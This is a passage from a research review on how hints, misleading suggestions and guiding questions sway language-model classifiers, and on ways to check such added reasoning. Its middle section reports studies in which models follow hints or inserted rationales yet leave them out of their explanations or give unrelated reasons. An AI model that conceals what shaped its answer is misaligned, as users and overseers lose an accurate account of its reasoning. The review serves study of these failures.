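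Actual shifts varied widely around the average, and much of the variation depended on the question and the suggested answer. The researchers describe this as

Δ = αₛ + η(q, i)

Here αₛ is the strength of source s, and η(q, i) is how easily a hint moves the model towards answer i on question q. The dog and friend hints tended to have large effects on the same question-answer pairs, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. This shared susceptibility might explain why three differently worded questions led gpt-4 to the same label in the lending example. The comparison is loose because a hint contains an answer, while the guiding questions did not.

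The shift was poorly matched to the reliability of the source. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift in Qwen and Gemma was still about +0.44, which raises the odds by more than half. They also described a predictor with a stated accuracy r on four-option questions. According to Bayes' rule, the shift should be

Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

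This is zero at an accuracy of 25 percent, which is no better than guessing, and negative below that. Both models still shifted towards the predictor's answer at these accuracies. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The models did move away from an answer when they were told outright in the hint that it was wrong, so they could use negative information in that form.

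One possible cause is training that rewards agreement with suggestions. The researchers trained a small artificial model on invented questions and rewarded it for following hints from two sources, one of which gave uninformative hints. It learned to follow both. The result shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did in Qwen or Gemma. Nobody knows yet whether the constant shift also holds in the largest models.

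### Whether models disclose what moved them

A model's explanation of its answer can reveal a misleading scaffold only if the explanation mentions the text that influenced the answer. Several studies from 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models with suggestions from a user. They then removed each suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in the four runs without it. They also instructed the model in each prompt to end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depended on.

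Wrong suggestions influenced the answer in only 0.6 to 5.9 percent of cases on trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent on questions about common misconceptions, so these models are much harder to sway with a bare suggestion than the small ones in the dog experiment. But when a suggestion, right or wrong, did change the answer, nine of the eleven models credited it only 1 to 31 percent of the time. The rate was 10 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17 percent for GPT-6.1-sol.

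The other two models credited suggestions more often, but not very accurately. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the suggestions that influenced its answer and 23 percent of those that made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71 and 65 percent, respectively, so its acknowledgments gave almost no information about which suggestions had influenced it.

Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer the user reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which twelve open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of them, a keyword search found words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent it found them in neither. A keyword search can't distinguish a passing mention from an admission of influence, so models probably admitted the hint's influence less often than they mentioned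 the hint.

In a related study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of cases overall, but in only 35.5 percent when the hint presented the wrong answer as the model's own choice in a previous conversation. This hint, another form of self-attribution, was the hardest of the text hints to detect from the reasoning. A different classifier put the overall figure at 82.6 percent, so the exact rates depend on the method of judging.

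Training a model to acknowledge hints in its reasoning doesn't necessarily make it acknowledge them in its final answers. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential hints that a model credits and the share of uninfluential ones that it leaves out. After such training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answers, the same as guessing. When the researchers trained the final statement directly, its score rose to 0.86.

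Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested rationales rather than user suggestions. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice at the start of each model's reasoning. One plausible reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, while an extreme one expressed hatred of humans.

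Without an inserted rationale, the obvious choice appeared in more than 99 percent of lists. With one, it appeared in 7 to 44 percent, depending on the model and the type of rationale. The researchers then asked why it was missing:

| Model | Disclosed an extreme rationale | Disclosed a plausible rationale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

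Otherwise, the models usually gave unrelated explanations, such as that they wanted to represent a range of scientific fields. The percentages cover all 30,000 runs with an inserted rationale, including some in which the model kept the obvious choice on the list, so they may understate how often the models disclosed a rationale that had influenced them. This possible understatement matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the obvious choice most often. It does not easily explain the low rates for Qwen3-8B.

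A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the reasoning soundly, either. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into twelve open models on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic. To pass their test, a model's reasoning and answer had to agree, or the model had to explain any change of position, and the inserted reasoning had to make some difference. The models failed in 49.7 percent of cases. Some made what the researchers call silent corrections, giving the right answer without rejecting the flawed reasoning before it. After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks, accuracy hardly predicted whether the stated reasoning had shaped the answer.

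A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier used a scaffold well. A classifier might call the remark about Sam a faulty generalization and explain that the speaker judges all students without evidence. It could have written that explanation after choosing the label unaided, after a guiding question pointed it to a real fault, or after the word "stereotypes" led it away from *ad hominem*.

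## Ways to check added reasoning before relying on it

A model's explanation often leaves out the text that influenced its answer, so users of a scaffold need other ways to check the added reasoning. Researchers have ranked questions by confidence, altered their wording, scored their relevance and trained models to ignore distractors. These checks differ in what they measure and the resources they require, and a question can pass any of them and still lead to the wrong label.

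### Ranking by confidence

Jeong and colleagues' confidence score measures the model's confidence in a label once a question has been added to the prompt, not whether the question is relevant. In the lending example, all three questions led to the label *faulty generalization*, so no ranking of them would have favoured *ad hominem*.

The earlier comparison with random rankings and no ranking gave these accuracies for the two GPT models. The random results are averages over five runs:

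| Dataset | gpt-3.5-turbo: none | Random | By confidence | gpt-4: none | Random | By confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPAGANDA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ARGOTARIO | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LOGIC | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| COVID-19 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CLIMATE | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

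Most of the benefit came from the questions, not the ranking. On CLIMATE, the unranked questions raised gpt-4's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.72, and the confidence ranking added only 0.06. On LOGIC and PROPAGANDA, it added 0.01. On COVID-19, gpt-4 scored 0.93 without a ranking and 0.86 with one, but if the test set has about 14 items, that difference is a single answer.

The CLIMATE results with randomly ordered questions are odd. Two models of different ability both fell to an accuracy of 0.31. Three questions have only six possible orders, so a random order matches the confidence order about one time in six. If gpt-4 kept its accuracy of 0.78 in those cases, it must have scored about 0.22 in the others, almost as low as with no questions at all. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it describes the confidence information as helpful and asks the classifier to rely on the ranking,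 but the same wording did far less harm on the other datasets. Someone should repeat this experiment before concluding that the order of the questions matters so much.

A model can also be overconfident. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Prompt ranking improved gpt-3.5-turbo's calibration, but the model remained somewhat overconfident. Ranking also requires three extra requests per text and access to the model's token probabilities.

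### Altering the wording

The altered-wording test comes closer to measuring whether a question's content matters. In that test, accuracy fell as related words replaced more of each question. Jeong and colleagues drew five random sets of 100 texts from their validation data and, to get a varied sample, kept the set with the most types of fallacy (18).

The test doesn't show that the original questions were relevant. Replacing words can turn a question into nonsense, and a classifier could do worse just because the question is garbled. For example, "Does the speaker's personal attack distract from the question?" might become "Does the microphone's private battle amuse from the answer?" The scores are also averages over 100 texts, so they don't show whether garbling the lending questions restored the label *ad hominem*.

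A better test would use an intact question written for a different text, much as Alloula and colleagues shuffled the notes they gave to safety judges. The question would still be grammatical but unrelated to the argument. Researchers could also paraphrase the original question to see how much the answer depends on wording alone. Both tests need gold labels to measure accuracy, so they can help evaluate a method but can't confirm the label of a new text.

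### Scoring a question's relevance

People can judge a question's relevance directly. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected almost 5,000 questions about 220 argumentative texts. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, and unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so. They labelled it invalid if it had one of these faults:

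- Its reasoning was wrong.
- It was unrelated to the text.
- It introduced a concept that the text didn't contain.
- It was so general that it could apply to any text.
- It didn't challenge any argument, as with a reading-comprehension question.

About 61 percent of the questions were useful, 23 percent unhelpful and 16 percent invalid. These rules would exclude the explanation and goal questions in the lending example, because both could apply to any argument. The counterargument question is harder to judge because it concerns appearance and money, which the speaker brings up, but is about how to combat a stereotype.

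The rules are difficult to apply consistently. Two annotators scored only 0.54 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Three language models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with people far less, scoring no more than 0.1. Rewording the instructions, adding examples and fine-tuning barely helped. Claude's agreement rose to 0.57 when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled, but a new argument has no labelled questions to match against. Newer models may do better, but that needs testing before anyone relies on them to filter guiding questions.

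*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* gives a more practical measure of how much a model-based filter helps. One model wrote eight questions about each text, and a second model chose three. On average, 59.3 percent of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9 percent with random selection and 93.5 percent with perfect selection. Useful questions were therefore usually available, but the second model achieved only 9 percent of the possible improvement over random selection.

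Even that improvement may be partly due to the scoring method. The researchers compared each question with a list of questions that people had labelled, and left it unscored if nothing on the list was similar enough. The share of unscored questions fell from 25.7 percent with random selection to 22.5 percent with the second model, while the combined share of unhelpful and invalid questions hardly changed, from 18.4 to 18.2 percent. The second model may simply have selected more questions that resembled those on the list.

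The prompt for choosing questions also told the model to treat repetition as a sign of importance. That helped in the competition, but it could be a mistake with guiding questions, because a model that misreads an argument may write several similar questions based on the same misreading.

**Removing part of the reasoning.** *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) describes a way to score the rationales a model gives when it judges whether a claim is true. The model writes several rationales for a claim, and the method groups their steps by what they check, such as whether the source is reliable. It then estimates how much the prediction changes without each kind of check. A rationale gets a higher score if it contains more of the checks that affect the prediction.

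The equivalent test for guiding questions would be to remove one from the prompt and see whether the label changes. This could easily miss the problem in the lending example, where each question by itself led to the label "faulty generalization". Removing one would probably leave the label unchanged, so all three would appear unimportant. Testing each question alone would reveal its influence. Neither test shows whether a question helps, because a misleading question can affect the answer as much as a helpful one.

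**Rating the reasoning's quality.** In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), three people rated model-written rationales from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, plausibility and fit with the task. A consistent rationale didn't contradict itself, for instance by describing an invention first as hardware and later as purely software. If the added reasoning is only a question about what the flaw in an argument is, it could score well on consistency despite being useless, because it contains no contradiction. The rating for fit with the task would be more likely to expose the problem.

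### Filtering distractors and training against them

Another approach is to leave the added text as it is and make the model better at ignoring the parts that don't help. Lee and colleagues tried this on NoisyBench with three models. The table shows their average scores with distractors that resembled the question:

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and reward for finding useful information |
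|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

These scores are harmonic means, as in the main NoisyBench results, but Qwen3-4B starts from a lower score here, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The prompting method, meant to help models find information in long inputs, made almost no difference to the two Qwen models. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on questions with various combinations of hints and distractors. This lowered the models' scores considerably, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had.

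Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, worked better. The outcome reward gave the model credit when a judge model accepted its final answer, so a right answer could earn credit even if the model had failed to filter out the distractor. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information during the reasoning. This raised Qwen3-4B's average by another 1.9 points and improved its scores on seven of the eleven tests.

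The second reward needs a reference that identifies the useful information. To use it with guiding questions, people would have to mark which questions help and why, the judgement that annotators found difficult. The training also requires access to the model's weights, so most users of commercial models couldn't do it. Masking attention heads, which Kukreja and colleagues used to recover 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors, requires the same access.

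Lee and colleagues also tested three methods that use a language model to rewrite the prompt or organise its context. These brought little improvement. They removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information the task required. The model doing the filtering was also vulnerable to distractors, so it could make the same mistake as the model that received the filtered prompt.

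### Inspecting the added argument first

An option that takes fewer resources is to ask the classifier to examine the added text before using it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such a prompt against arguments for wrong answers to MMLU questions. The model had to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements and explain why they should not affect its reasoning. It then had to answer from the original question, the facts and its own judgement.

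With this prompt, several models adopted the wrong answer less often and kept their original answer more often. But the test included only questions the models had answered correctly at first, so every argument they saw was for a wrong answer. A model that rejected all advice would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can also stop a model from making useful changes to its answer.

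Some of the improvement may have come from letting the models reason before answering. The ordinary prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, while the new one called for an evaluation first. In a separate experiment, an instruction to think step by step slightly reduced persuasion on its own.

A more neutral version of guiding questions could have the classifier state which step of the argument each question concerns and what in the text is relevant to it, then use or ignore the question on that basis. This would take little effort, but researchers would have to count helpful flips as well as harmful ones to know whether it improved accuracy.

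### Deciding input by input

Using a scaffold only on texts that need it might avoid some harm. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, comparing direct answers, normal answers and step-by-step reasoning. The best option varied widely. Compared with answering directly, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on simple mathematics problems from 8 to 74 percent, but lowered it on a set of difficult science questions from 34 to 25 percent.

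Their method measures the model's uncertainty over the first 64 tokens of a normal answer. The uncertainty at each token is its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of v as the next token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33, because the model is more certain. When entropy falls steadily over the 64 tokens, the method chooses step-by-step reasoning. When it rises clearly, the method chooses a direct answer, and in unclear cases it keeps the normal prompt.

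The method mainly saved tokens. Across seven models, different versions used 16 to 55 percent fewer at comparable accuracy. The researchers also tried generating a direct answer alongside the longer one and choosing between them. When they used the correct answer to choose, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points on four models. Without it, determining which answer was right was much harder than noticing that the two differed. A practical selector based on the direct answer's token probabilities recovered only 3.1 to 15.1 percent of the gain on three models, less than one percentage point at best, and lowered accuracy on the fourth.

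The 64-token measurement doesn't suit a classifier that returns only a short label. A simpler rule would be to run the base prompt and add guiding questions only if the two most likely labels have similar probabilities. Jeong and colleagues support this idea with their finding that their questions helped gpt-3.5-turbo most when its confidence was low. But close decisions are also the easiest for an irrelevant question to change. If gpt-4 was nearly undecided in the lending example, the rule would have added the questions and produced the same wrong answer.

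### A worked check on the lending example

A reader can combine several of these checks. In the lending text, the speaker asks why anyone would lend money to someone who looks unemployed.

One check is to run both the base prompt and the scaffold and compare their labels. The base prompt led to *ad hominem*, while each guiding question led to faulty generalization. This disagreement is enough to mark the text for further checks, and spotting it doesn't require the gold label. The agreement between the three questions shouldn't count as three votes, because the same model wrote all of them and may have made the same mistake each time.

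**One check is to ask which inference each question tests.** In one example, a speaker infers a person's finances from their appearance, and from that concludes that nobody should lend to them. The remark also belittles the person.

| Question | Subject | Inference it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counterargument | How to combat the stereotype that appearance reveals a person's finances | The step from appearance to finances, which it assumes is wrong |
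| Explanation | What the flaw in the argument is | None in particular |
| Goal | Which fallacies the text contains and how they affect it | None in particular |

The counterargument question is more relevant than Jeong and colleagues imply by calling it an unrelated topic, but it supports only one of the two labels. None of the questions is about whether the speaker attacks the person instead of discussing the loan. A fairer prompt would include that question beside a neutral one about whether appearance is good evidence of someone's finances. In the rebuttal experiments, models also distinguished right answers from wrong ones best when they were given both sides together.

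One check is to compare the guiding questions with an irrelevant control question, such as "How does rainy weather affect the number of people who visit museums?" The control should have about the same length and form as the guiding questions but no words that suggest a fallacy.

The length of the added text matters because Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless text could make an argument more persuasive. Their persuading model changed another model's answer 46.3 percent of the time without its reasoning attached and 65.8 percent of the time with it. With the same amount of meaningless padding in place of the reasoning, the rate was still 62.3 percent. Twenty tokens of padding, roughly the length of a guiding question, raised the rate only from 46.3 to 47.0 percent, but 20 random tokens raised it to 54.7 percent, so even a short control can have an effect.

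Running each prompt ten times would help separate the question's effect from ordinary variation. These are two invented sets of results, showing how often the answer is *ad hominem*:

| Base prompt | Irrelevant control | Counterargument question | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The original answer was unstable, and almost any added text changes it |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Something in the question's content changed the answer |

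The second pattern would still not show whether the question revealed a real fault or merely contained a cue, such as the word "stereotype".

**A person can review the disagreement.** The reviewer should see the text, both labels and the reasons for each, but not which label came from the scaffold. They might choose *ad hominem* because the speaker disparages the borrower, or faulty generalization because appearance is weak evidence of someone's finances. If they accept both, forcing a choice would hide the ambiguity.

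Running everything once takes 14 requests: six to write the augmentations and questions, five to classify the text with the different prompts, and three to identify the inference each question tests. Running each classification prompt ten times raises the total to 59. It makes sense to start with single runs and repeat them only when the labels differ.

Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay results give a rough idea of how much it could help to review items where two prompts disagree. Their original and revised prompts disagreed on 13 of 49 items. If a reviewer had chosen the correct answer every time, the final score would have been 42 of 49, compared with 36 for the revised prompt alone. Both prompts gave the same wrong answer on the other seven items, so this kind of review would have missed them.

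Nobody appears to have tested this combination of checks on fallacy classification. Its weakest step is asking a model which inference a question tests, because the checking model can make the same error as the model that wrote the question. If both treat the lending remark mainly as a generalization, the checker may approve the stereotype question and miss the personal attack. A different model might catch the error or share it, so a person should check a sample of the cases where all the answers agree.
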